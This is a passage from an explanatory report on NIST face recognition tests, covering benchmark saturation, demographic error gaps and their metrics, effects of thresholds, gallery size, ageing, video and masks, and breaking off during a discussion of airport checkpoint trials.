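Grother and colleagues calculated that one false positive in 400 searches of a 12-million gallery corresponds to a false match rate of about one in five billion, which is roughly 5,000 times stricter than one in a million. Two algorithms can both accept nearly every genuine pair at the lenient setting yet differ widely at the strict one, because an algorithm that gives genuine pairs only fairly high scores will start to reject them.

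Klare therefore wants NIST to report 1:1 results at false match rates of one in ten million and one in 100 million. To observe 100 false matches at a rate of one in 100 million, NIST would need ten billion comparisons between different people, which it could get by comparing everyone in a set of about 141,000 people with everyone else in it. But the stricter threshold would be useful only if the identity labels were accurate enough. If just 100 people in the set were listed under a second identity, they could produce 100 apparent false matches, and the test would again be measuring clerical mistakes.

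### Did progress really slow down?

Developers had apparently not run out of ideas, because errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees kept falling, about as fast as strict-threshold search errors had between 2013 and 2018. Klare adds that several algorithms can now match a side view to a gallery of 1.6 million frontal photos and rank the right person first about 95% of the time.

Paravision's results show the same split. In July 2025, the company said its new generation of software made 66.6% fewer errors than the previous one when searching with full side views, but only 6.9% fewer on 1:1 comparisons of border and kiosk photos, according to Biometric Update.

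Saturation doesn't explain the kiosk result very well. Kiosk photos come from machines, such as cash dispensers, that weren't designed for face recognition. In NIST's 2021 searches, even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20% on these photos, so there was plenty of room to improve. Grother and colleagues blamed faces cut off at the edge of the picture and heads bent far forward. Some of those pictures may not show enough of the face. Developers may also have already made the easy gains and found the rest difficult.

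To find out, someone would have to go through the remaining errors by hand, as NIST did with the 600 misses in 2018. Klare asked NIST to publish such an analysis. Without one, the flat mugshot curve is good evidence that the 1:1 test has saturated, but the slow progress on border and kiosk photos could well be a real slowdown. Either way, a forecaster in 2022 who extended the earlier pace to those photos would have been too optimistic.

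### New photos, and the results since

NIST began adding harder pictures before the mugshot scores flattened. In December 2020 it added border and kiosk photos to the search test and kept the mugshots so the old series could continue. Grother's April 2025 plans included three new photo sets, larger galleries, more side views and webcam pictures, and photos taken more than 20 years apart. He also listed lower false match rates and an option for algorithms to reject a photo.

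The rejection option addresses a problem that Klare also raised. When every leading algorithm fails on the same terrible photo, the most useful thing the software can do is request another one. But NIST's usual scoring counts a refusal as a miss, so software gets no credit for correctly rejecting a useless photo.

Klare also wanted NIST to make its video test part of the continuous programme. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes the test as searching for people who are not cooperating with the camera. Klare believes errors on such unposed pictures are still falling exponentially, which a programme built around posed portraits would largely miss. In April 2025 Grother had not yet decided whether the video test would become continuous.

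In August 2025 NIST closed its face and iris tests until 8 September to upgrade its computers and install new photo sets. The 1:1 test has since changed. Klare counted seven datasets in April 2025, while Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary from October 2026, lists six scenarios.

Unless NIST also runs some of the older algorithms on the new photos, a change in the best score after the pause might reflect the photos as much as the algorithms.

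The leading 1:1 entries changed little between January and March 2026, apart from a strong new entry from Rank One Computing, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches and said it had cut its errors by more than 40% when searching border photos against visa photos. Both claims are the company's own, and the 40% is relative to its 2025 entry, so the best score from any developer may have improved by much less. If the best score did improve by more than 40%, progress on border photos was faster than in the years Klare examined.

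### Which version of the problem is solved?

Klare told government agencies that dozens of suppliers now offer top-tier accuracy, so they can choose between them on cost, customer support and hardware. The results support this for comparing two good frontal photos, where the ten best algorithms are nearly tied and a buyer would gain little by choosing the first over the eighth.

In 2021, Grother and colleagues rejected the claim that face recognition is a solved problem for people who cooperate with the camera, even though the best algorithms ranked the right person first in nearly 99.9% of mugshot searches. When they allowed only one false positive in 1,000 searches, all but two of the leading algorithms they compared missed more than 8% of the people in the gallery. With kiosk photos, error rates above 20% were common.

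The same objection still held in 2026, although accuracy had improved. Side-view searches succeed 95% of the time, but they fail about 40 times as often as the best mugshot searches did in 2023, even though the gallery is much smaller. In June 2026 Grother still said a match was guaranteed only with a recent algorithm and a photo within the capture envelope. Developers have solved the narrower task of finding someone from a recent, frontal, well-lit photo when a person will check the result.

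Even for that task, a saturated score limits what a buyer can know. If wrong labels account for 0.06% of searches, a true miss rate of 0.01% is hard to tell from one of 0.03%. An agency that ran 100,000 searches a day for enrolled people would miss 10 of them at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. Its own database would also contain clerical errors, which Grother and colleagues advise adding to the published miss rates. An analyst should therefore subtract NIST's label errors to judge the algorithm, then add the agency's own to predict how often its searches will fail.

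## Demographic gaps and whether they closed

The error rates given so far are averages over everyone in a photo collection, so they can fall while the software still fails some groups more often than others. A demographic differential is a difference in error rate, at the same threshold, between groups defined by sex, age or region of birth. A false negative differential is a difference in how often the software fails to match two photos of the same person, and a false positive differential is a difference in how often it matches photos of two different people.

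### Why error rates differ between groups

A false negative happens when a person looks different in two photos, and photography is a major reason some groups have more of them. Dark skin reflects less light, as Grother, Ngan and Watson explain in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, and many cameras store only 256 levels of brightness. If the exposure suits a bright highlight on the forehead, the rest of the face may be stored in a few dark levels, with too little detail for the algorithm. Too much light causes the same loss of detail in fair skin. A fixed camera also photographs very tall and very short people at an angle, as NIST notes on *FRTE Demographics*, its web page of results by group. Better lighting, a better camera or a second attempt can remove much of this gap without changing the algorithm.

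False positive rates vary between groups even when every photo is excellent, because an algorithm tends to give pairs of strangers from some groups higher similarity scores than pairs from others. NIST suggests that this can happen when developers train on too few photos of a group, which would leave the network less able to tell its members apart.

A small shift in scores can cause a large gap in false positive rates, because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average for group A. About 1 in 32,000 pairs of strangers in group A will then match by mistake. If scores in group B run one standard deviation higher, the same threshold is only three standard deviations above group B's average, and about 1 in 740 pairs will match, which is 43 times the rate in group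 A. Real scores don't follow an exact bell curve, so these figures are only illustrative.

*Gender Shades*, a widely cited 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a single photo. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study measured neither differential, because such programs sort one photo into fixed categories, whereas a recognition algorithm compares templates from two photos. A recognition algorithm could correctly match two photos of a woman whom another program had taken for a man. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that many people nevertheless cited such results as evidence against face recognition, and they carried out their own study to measure the equivalent effects in recognition.

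### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were mugshots, visa photos, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. The mugshot records included race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race. They included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where the proxy is reasonable.

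To measure false matches, Grother and colleagues compared 442,019 application portraits with 441,517 portraits of other people, making 195 billion comparisons for each of 126 algorithms. They set a single threshold for each algorithm, at which about 3 in 100,000 random pairs of mugshots would match. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold for each group until all groups have the same false positive rate, and then compare only the misses. Grother and colleagues object that this hides the false positive gap, because nearly all real systems use one threshold for everyone.

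Random pairs also understated the risk from real impostors, who would choose a document stolen from someone of their own sex, age and origin. When the researchers paired people this way, their example algorithm's false match rate rose more than tenfold within each country.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of gap | 10-fold to over 100-fold | Under 3-fold |
| Origin, in application or border photos | Highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europe | Higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, in border photos |
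| Race, in mugshots | Highest for American Indians, raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians, lowest for black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher in women | Often higher in women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher in children and the elderly | Often higher in younger people, with many exceptions |

Some results fit the explanations based on training data and photography. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Black people had the fewest false negatives in mugshots, which police take with equipment designed to photograph people of all races well. In hurried border pictures, however, people born in Africa had more false negatives. Grother and colleagues did not test these causes, and they warn that the mugshot result might come from differences in the time between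 photos.

Most 1:N algorithms had gaps like those in 1:1 algorithms, but Grother and colleagues could not detect any false positive differential in those from a few developers, including Idemia. One of these algorithms, from NEC, was on many measures the most accurate they had ever evaluated. Even in 2019, then, an algorithm could search accurately without large false positive gaps.

### Putting a gap into one number

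NIST's 1:1 table divides people into 50 groups, from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Readers need some way to summarise 50 false match rates, and in July 2022 NIST published a draft report on how to do it. The agency considered several measures and found none perfectly suited, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Its leading candidate compares the worst group with the geometric mean of all n groups:

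Max/GeoMean = highest group rate ÷ (rate₁ × rate₂ × … × rateₙ)^(1/n)

A Max/GeoMean of 1 means all groups have the same rate. The geometric mean is less sensitive than an ordinary average to one very high rate, so a group with terrible results does less to raise the baseline it is compared with. NIST also reports the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The Gini coefficient measures how far apart the groups' rates are on average, relative to the mean rate, and is 0 when all rates are equal. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, an international standard has required both Max/GeoMean and the Gini coefficient since 2024.

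The invented rates below show how such ratios behave. They are false matches per million comparisons.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Worst ÷ best | Max/GeoMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 8 |
| All groups improve tenfold | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 64 | 8 |
| Only group D improves | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Only group A improves | 0.1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 640 | 14.2 |

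If all rates fall tenfold, group D avoids about 58 false matches per million and group A avoids about one, but neither ratio changes. If only group A's rate falls, both ratios rise even though no group is worse off. An algorithm with equally high rates for every group would score 1, the best possible score. Judging whether a gap has closed therefore requires both the ratio and the rates.

In the 2022 results, Max/GeoMean was almost always between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but ranged from just over 6 to over 300 for false matches.

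### Did the gaps shrink?

The gap in false negative rates between groups is now tiny in absolute terms for good algorithms on reasonable photos, but the ratio has not clearly fallen. In 2019, false negative rates ranged from under 0.5% to over 10% depending on the algorithm, and groups usually differed by less than a factor of three. In 2024, Grother and colleagues presented results for a competitive US algorithm whose false negative rate was 0.16% for people from one region of birth and 0.54% for people from another. The ratio is about 3.4, but the difference is only 38 extra rejections per 10,000 genuine attempts. Rates of 3% and 9% would have a ratio of three and produce 600 extra rejections.

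Gaps in missed matches shrank mostly because average accuracy improved. Rank One Computing cut its false non-match rate in the 1:1 test from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023, at a false match rate of one in a million. When misses are that rare, a threefold difference between groups affects very few people, even if the developer did nothing to reduce the ratio.

NIST fixes the average false match rates in its table, here at 3 in 100,000, so they can't fall in the same way. But an operator can turn better accuracy into fewer false matches by raising the threshold. The rate then falls in every group, but the ratio between groups may not change, as in the second row of the invented table.

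The table compares the ratios for two example algorithms. In 2019, Grother and colleagues described the first, from Imperial College London, as among the more accurate. The second, from Innovatrics, dates from March 2023, and Grother used it in the June 2026 talk. The rates are for comparisons of two different men from the same country and age band, and the last two columns follow from NIST's charts.

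| Both men born in | Imperial College, 2019, ages 35–50 | Innovatrics, 2023, ages 20–35 | Multiple of Polish rate, 2019 | Multiple of Polish rate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 29,500 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 3,700 | 8 | 6 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 3,900 | 30 | 6 |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,700 | 12 | 9 |
| Mexico | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 21 | 9 |
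| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 1,600 | 44 | 15 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,550 | 18 | 15 |

The gap in false match rates between Chinese and Polish men is much smaller for the newer algorithm, while the gap between Ghanaian and Polish men is almost the same. Across the 22 countries in both charts, the ratio of the highest false match rate to the lowest fell from about 70 to about 26. But the algorithms come from different developers and the men are from different age bands, so this is weak evidence about the industry. The 2019 chart also included men born in Somalia, whose false match rate was about 1 in 150, and the newer chart omits them.

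Young men are also an easy case. For the same Innovatrics algorithm at the same threshold, Grother gives a false match rate of about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for Polish men aged 20–35 is 1 in 24,000 in one chart from the talk and 1 in 16,000 in another. Even at the higher rate for Polish men, the rate for the older Nigerian women is about 220 times as high.

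High average accuracy did not guarantee a small gap between demographic groups. In his talk, Grother uses a December 2020 entry from the Chinese company CloudWalk to examine whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased. With the threshold set for an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000, the algorithm's rate in the worst group reached about 1 in 150.

NIST's test gave developers little reason to close demographic gaps. NIST had sent developers of 1:1 algorithms their results by group since 2017, but Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a prime incentive in the test was to reduce false negatives overall. A company could rise in the rankings without narrowing the gap in false positives between groups. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) noted that error rates in many systems still differed between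 groups despite yearly gains in performance. Biometric Update interpreted NIST's 2022 results as showing that bias had decreased, but added that it was hard to measure by how much.

### What a gap does to a search

The false match rates for Polish and Ghanaian men are small for a single comparison, but the chance of a false match grows when an operator searches a whole gallery. Suppose a gallery holds 10,000 men aged 20–35, all born in Poland, and the operator searches it for another Polish man of that age who isn't enrolled. By the formula for gallery searches, 1 − (1 − f)^N, the chance of at least one false match is about 34% when the false match rate f is 1 in 24,000. If the man and everyone in the gallery are Ghanaian instead, f is 1 in 1,550 and the chance is about 99.8% with the same software and threshold.

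No sensible operator would accept either figure. To limit false matches to one search in 1,000, f would have to be about 1 in 10 million, which requires a threshold strict enough to cut the Polish rate about 400-fold or the Ghanaian rate about 6,500-fold. Grother and colleagues advise setting the threshold to limit false positives in the worst-affected group. This protects everyone from false positives, but it also causes more misses in every group, including those that had few false positives to begin with.

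The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to go wrong, but some people have more lookalikes than others. If half of the Polish men never matched a stranger and the other half did so at twice the average rate, the average f would be unchanged. But the chance of a false match would fall from 34% to 28%, because the false matches would be concentrated in fewer searches. The formula therefore tends to overestimate this chance when people within a group vary a lot.

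Grother extends the calculation to galleries that mix demographic groups, as real ones do. The number of false positives then depends on who is searched for, who is in the gallery, and how often members of each group match each other. In one of Grother's examples, the gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with an FMR of 1 in 10 million. The example assumes that nobody matches across groups. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery, the smaller group produces about 200 false positives and the larger one about 8, so a fifth of the gallery accounts for 96% of them. The smaller group would produce even more false positives if it made up more of the gallery or if the operator searched for its members more often.

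Some 1:N algorithms do not follow the formula. Most compare the search photo with each enrolled photo separately and then sort the scores, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not, and the false positive rate of that minority stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. An algorithm could achieve this by using all the scores together. If a photo resembled hundreds of people in the gallery about equally well, the algorithm could lower all their scores, which would reduce false positives in the groups where strangers tend to score high. A 1:1 comparison involves only two photos, so this correction isn't available. The algorithms without detectable demographic gaps in 2019 also tended to keep false positives steady as galleries grew.

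A buyer therefore can't rely on the formula for these algorithms and has to use results from actual searches, which NIST now publishes. As of December 2025, the gallery for this test held border photos of about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, and NIST searched it with 858,098 better-quality photos.

The gaps varied widely between algorithms. In examples NIST picked out, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women in one case, and about 19 times as high for West African women in another. Elsewhere in the same table, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. In a June 2026 talk, Grother highlighted a 44-fold difference in this kind of test.

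The make-up of the gallery distorts these ratios. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches occur within a group and the formula roughly holds, the 200-fold gap shrinks to at least 60-fold in the underlying false match rates, because East Asian women had more people to be confused with. The 19-fold gap grows to about 50-fold, because West African women had fewer. The two ratios may therefore reflect similar weaknesses in the software, even though they differ by a factor of ten in the table.

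Some algorithms had very small demographic gaps in 2019 and others had very large ones, and both kinds still exist. The best developers' gaps have changed much less than average accuracy has, because some of those developers had already removed any detectable gap in 1:N search. NIST's examples don't show whether the typical gap shrank, but its table gives submission dates, so someone could find out by tracking each developer's results over time.

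### Why people read the same results differently

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, argued that the 2019 study's main finding was good news, confirming that face recognition worked far better across racial and other groups than earlier reports had suggested. Companies have since made similar claims for their own products. In 2022 Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups and said its algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

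A company can truthfully claim equal error rates for the groups it picks and still leave out a large gap elsewhere. Corsight announced in 2022 that its algorithm had equal false match rates for black and white test groups. NIST's Max/GeoMean ratio divides the error rate of the worst group by the geometric mean across groups, so 1 means equality. In the July 2022 results, Corsight's ratio was 1.01 for false non-matches but 20.63 for false matches.

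Critics of police use focus on the systems police actually use. In *The Perpetual Line-up* (2016), Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown Law argued that errors would fall most heavily on African Americans, who are over-represented in mugshot databases, and that police forces were not testing for such bias. On this view, it helps little that one company has closed the gap if a police force uses another company's software or an old version. Grother's calculation for mixed galleries supports part of the argument, since a group with many people in the gallery gets more false matches even if the false match rate is the same for everyone. The argument is weaker for investigations because they use no threshold, so gaps in the software's false positive rate make no difference there, as Grother and colleagues explained in 2019.

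NIST's own statements don't fully support either side. A NIST presentation in 2022 described false negative differences in cooperative photos as small and false match differences as "massive". Grother and colleagues said in 2024 that false match rates could differ by a factor of 1,000 between groups, but also that some 1:N algorithms stabilise their false alarm rates. Later that year, Grother listed false positives across demographic groups as an unsolved problem for "many" developers, which leaves open that others had solved it.

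The industry and its critics mostly accept the same measurements. The industry tends to cite the best algorithms and absolute error rates, while critics focus more on the typical system and the ratio of error rates between groups. The best algorithms are the relevant ones for a border agency that is choosing new software and can reject most suppliers. Someone stopped by a shop's security guards has no say in which algorithm the shop bought, so the range across the whole market matters more to them.

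They also disagree about how large a gap is acceptable, which NIST's tests can't settle. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever formally specified a tolerable differential for any biometric application. The tolerable size would have to depend on the use. After a false negative at a phone's lock screen, the user has to try again, and a false positive at a casino might get someone free hospitality meant for a big spender. But a false positive in a search for a suspect can contribute to a wrongful arrest, so even a threefold ratio might be too much if the operator runs enough searches.

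## The same algorithm under harder conditions

Error rates also depend on factors other than who is in the photo, such as the threshold, the gallery size, the age of the enrolled photo and the camera. A change in any of these can raise the same algorithm's error rate by as much as years of measured progress had lowered it.

### Why a strict threshold costs so much

Searching a gallery of 12 million people, Microsoft's June 2018 algorithm failed to rank the right face first in 0.45% of searches for enrolled people. The miss rate rose to 15.8% when the right face also had to score above a threshold set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001. Grother and colleagues ran 154,549 searches for enrolled people, so in roughly 23,700 of them the right face came first but scored below the threshold.

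The right face must outscore the 12 million strangers in one search to rank first, but to pass the threshold it must score higher than the best-matching stranger does in 999 of every 1,000 searches.

If strangers' scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 12 million scores typically lies about 5.3 standard deviations above the average, and the threshold lies at about 6.4. A genuine match that scores 6 standard deviations above the average will rank first in about 99% of searches but still fall below the threshold. Twins and duplicate identities probably make the real gap between the highest stranger's score and the threshold wider.

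Genuine matches score weakly mainly because one of the photos is poor or the person has aged. Grother and colleagues estimated that this affected at least 10% of images. A search with one of these images often finds the right person, but with a score no better than a false positive's. In 2024, Grother and colleagues reported that NIST had searched for a staff member's sister among 12 million mugshots and a photo of the staff member. Ten algorithms ranked the staff member first, with a weak score. The score alone doesn't distinguish that false positive from a correct match to a bad photo.

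### Larger galleries and older photos

Adding people to a gallery adds lookalikes, and some of them displace the right person from first place. This happens slowly. Microsoft's top-rank miss rate was 0.27% with 640,000 people and 0.45% with 12 million. Grother and colleagues fitted a power law to such results:

FNIR(N) ≈ a × N^b

For Microsoft's algorithm b was 0.17, so doubling the gallery raised misses by about 12%. For Yitu's it was 0.08.

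The error floor, about 0.18% at every gallery size, hides part of the effect. After subtracting it, Microsoft's miss rate tripled from about 0.09% to 0.27%, which implies an exponent nearer 0.37. That is still slow growth for a gallery 19 times as large, and it explains why searching a whole country's photos is feasible. But the law covers only top-rank misses, not those caused by the stricter threshold that a larger gallery needs.

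Time between photos had a larger effect. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with more than ten million later photos. The table gives top-rank miss rates for five of the algorithms.

| | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 18 years | Increase, 2 to 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.32% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 5-fold |
| Yitu | 0.66% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 5-fold |
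| Megvii | 0.94% | 4.7% | 11.1% | 12-fold |
| ISystems | 1.01% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4-fold |
| Rank One | 2.12% | 7.1% | 15.4% | 7-fold |

Megvii and ISystems missed almost the same number of people when the photos were two years apart, but at 18 years Megvii missed nearly three times as many as ISystems. A buyer who compared them on recent photos would not have seen this difference. Ageing may not explain the whole increase in misses, because photos 18 years apart must come from opposite ends of a collection that began in 2000, and the older cameras may have been worse.

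Children's faces change much faster. In a test with border photos, a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched a gallery of 1.6 million people. It missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who had been enrolled in their early teens ten years earlier, according to Grother. Accuracy was best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other algorithms did much better with teenagers, so part of the problem is the software. The rest is hard to avoid without taking a new photo, which is one purpose of renewing passports.

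A gallery's owner can also keep more photos of each person. When Grother and colleagues enrolled all of each person's mugshots instead of only the latest, Microsoft's corrected top-rank miss rate with 12 million people fell from 0.27% to 0.19%.

### The capture envelope

The capture envelope covers pose, lighting, resolution, expression, blur, compression, lens distortion and anything that hides part of the face. Grother gives pose limits of 5 degrees for turning the head sideways or tipping it up or down, and 8 degrees for tilting it towards a shoulder.

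Good algorithms often succeed far outside those limits, as when they found Grother's 2004 portrait from a full-profile photo. But users can count on success only within those limits. Beyond them, results depend on the algorithm, the person and the other defects in the picture, and one successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often an algorithm will succeed.

Photos taken outside the conditions an algorithm handles well can cause false matches as well as misses, because a bad photo does not always lower the similarity score. Grother shows two different people receiving a high score when a face image of 32 by 24 pixels was compared with one of 142 by 142. He also shows that false match and false non-match rates both rise as the head turns.

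A likely reason is that the network produces a template for any image, however little detail the image contains. A 32 by 24 picture has 768 pixels, about 1/75 as many as a small 240 by 240 webcam picture. Most of the detail that distinguishes one face from another is lost. The blur and general pattern of light and dark that remain are common to many people, so their templates can end up close together.

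An operator who picks a threshold for a false match rate of one in a million is relying on measurements from ordinary photos. The same threshold can produce false matches with many more strangers when the photos are tiny or the faces are turned away. Grother advises keeping such images out of the network altogether, which requires checking size and quality before the comparison starts.

### People who aren't posing

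Video of people walking past a camera combines several of these problems. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) tested 36 algorithms that 16 companies had submitted in December 2015. One NEC algorithm, generally the best in the test, searched a gallery of only 480 people. It failed to rank the right person first in 1% of cases at a boarding gate, 14% in a sports arena and 42% in television footage of celebrities.

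Small differences in installation affected accuracy. In a queue at the arena, lowering the camera from eight feet above the floor to six cut 3M Cogent's miss rate from 63% to 43%, but NEC's only from 15% to 13%. No algorithm could recognise people who never looked up from their phones. On a mock aircraft boarding bridge, the researchers used a screen to draw people's eyes towards the camera and a bottleneck to slow them down. The best algorithm then missed 6% of people, against 20% in an ordinary concourse with the same gallery size and the same limit of ten false positives, though that limit was more lenient on the bridge because there was less footage.

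The 2024 round reused older footage and added footage from outdoor, long-range and elevated cameras, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). Hom and colleagues compared the best results on the older sets.

| Footage | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
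| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large under every condition, and conditions in which nearly half of searches failed in 2015 now produce no measured misses. The true miss rates may still be above zero. The boarding gate footage features 250 actors, and if each counts once, a true miss rate of 1% could produce no misses.

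Progress was slower on the worst images. Over the roughly 104 months between the two rounds, the figures imply that errors halved every 37 months on the concourse test and every 64 months on the journalism test. Errors on mugshots had halved every 13.5 to 21.5 months between 2013 and 2018, but the video period also includes later years, when mugshot scores were improving more slowly. Only 11 developers entered the 2024 round, and Microsoft and SenseTime, both past leaders on mugshots, did not enter. The best video systems may therefore be better than the table suggests.

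Distance also limits recognition. Hom and colleagues filmed cooperative people through long lenses and searched for them in a gallery of 48,000 at an FPIR of 0.01. Recognition was possible at 300 metres, even when warm air distorted the picture, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

At such ranges, developers have started to use more than the face. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) evaluated five systems that match people on whatever features a short clip provides, using footage shot from up to 500 metres away and at downward angles of up to 30 degrees. FarSight, described in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), combines face, body shape and gait. Its developers report that, at a false match rate of one in 1,000, a new version accepted 34.1 percentage points more genuine pairs than the old one. The old version must therefore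 have missed at least 34% of genuine pairs, at a setting a thousand times more lenient than NIST's default for 1:1 tests.

### Masks as a natural experiment

In early 2020 millions of people began wearing masks, and face recognition software trained mostly on bare faces suddenly had to work on covered ones. NIST could isolate the effect of masks by changing nothing else in an existing 1:1 test. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, used software to draw masks onto the test's border photos, then compared them with unmasked application portraits. They ran 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic, on 6.2 million photos of a million people.

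At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the largest mask, which hid about 70% of the face, raised the share of genuine pairs that the most accurate algorithms missed from 0.3% to about 5%. For other algorithms, the share rose from under 1% to between 20% and 50%. Two products with similar scores on bare faces could therefore differ tenfold on masked ones, and a buyer could not have told from the bare-face scores which would do better. Even a mask worn below the nose raised the median algorithm's miss rate about tenfold. A second attempt, the usual remedy at a gate, may not help when the algorithm fails on masks systematically.

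Some developers quickly reduced their errors on masked faces. In *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (2020), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka show one company's miss rate falling from 43% before March 2020 to 5% in July. They estimated that masks had set the technology back by two to three years. By November they had tested 65 newer algorithms for *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), and some developers had cut their errors tenfold.

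The typical algorithm improved much less. The median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and some algorithms that did well on bare faces still missed 10% to 40% of masked ones. The lowest miss rate with the largest mask stayed at about 5% in both reports. The companies that recovered fast were mostly reaching a level that a few rivals had already reached without trying to. All the new algorithms did worse with masks than without them, perhaps because the visible part of a face contains less information.

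NIST didn't know which developers had retrained their software for masks, so it inferred this from the results. The drawn masks fitted each face neatly and couldn't affect a camera's exposure or focus, so real masks may cause more errors.

Masks also affected false matches. Strangers matched slightly less often than usual when only one photo showed a mask, but when both did, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. As with tiny images, this is probably because the two pictures had less of the face to distinguish them and more in common. Algorithms from Idemia and Pensees kept their false match rates roughly constant, so developers could avoid the problem. An airport that photographed masked passengers at check-in and again at the gate would have needed to know whether its algorithm did the same.

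### Does NIST test only good photos?

NIST tests algorithms on poor pictures as well as good ones, though a common objection is that its results come from flattering pictures. Grother and colleagues listed this objection as a misconception in their 2024 talk and showed webcam photos from the US southern border that NIST searches against mugshots. The 2018 search test also included 3.2 million webcam pictures, 2.5 million press and amateur photos, and 90,000 faces from surveillance-style video. The webcam pictures measured 240 by 240 pixels. Many had low contrast or showed turned heads, and compression had shrunk the files to between 4 and 7 kilobytes, compared with 18 to 36 for many mugshots.

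The objection is wrong about what NIST tests. It applies better to the scores people quote, because most of the famous ones come from mugshots, which made up over four-fifths of the photos in the 2018 test. Knowing that a photo came from a webcam also doesn't tell you much about how hard it is to match. The best algorithms in the mask study missed only 0.3% of border webcam photos of unmasked faces, but even good algorithms often missed more than 20% of the kiosk photos in the 2021 searches.

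Some conditions remain outside these tests. The 2017 video evaluation didn't cover body-worn cameras, drones, or people who deliberately hide from cameras. The 2024 round added drones.

Even where NIST has tested every kind of photo an agency receives, the agency has to weight the results by its own mix of photos. Suppose 90% of its searches use good portraits, with a miss rate of 0.12%, and 10% use kiosk-like photos, with a miss rate of 20%. It will miss 2.1% of people overall, and the kiosk-like photos will account for 95% of those misses. A new algorithm that halves the miss rate on portraits would lower the overall rate only to about 2.05%, while one that halves it on the kiosk-like photos would lower the overall rate to 1.1%.

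## What happened in police and border use

An airport or a police force uses an algorithm together with cameras, a gallery, a threshold and staff, and any of these can fail. NIST's figures cover only the algorithm. Measuring the rest requires sending people past real cameras or checking what officers did with real matches, so those results are much scarcer.

### Airport checkpoints

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested whole systems in its Biometric Technology Rallies in Maryland. These are scenario tests, in which volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint. In March 2018, 364 people completed 4,368 trials, according to Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*. HSToday reported that matching had improved by then, but that many systems were slow to get a picture.

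A checkpoint has to photograph a face before it can match it, so its success rate is a product:

share of people identified = share captured × share of captured faces matched

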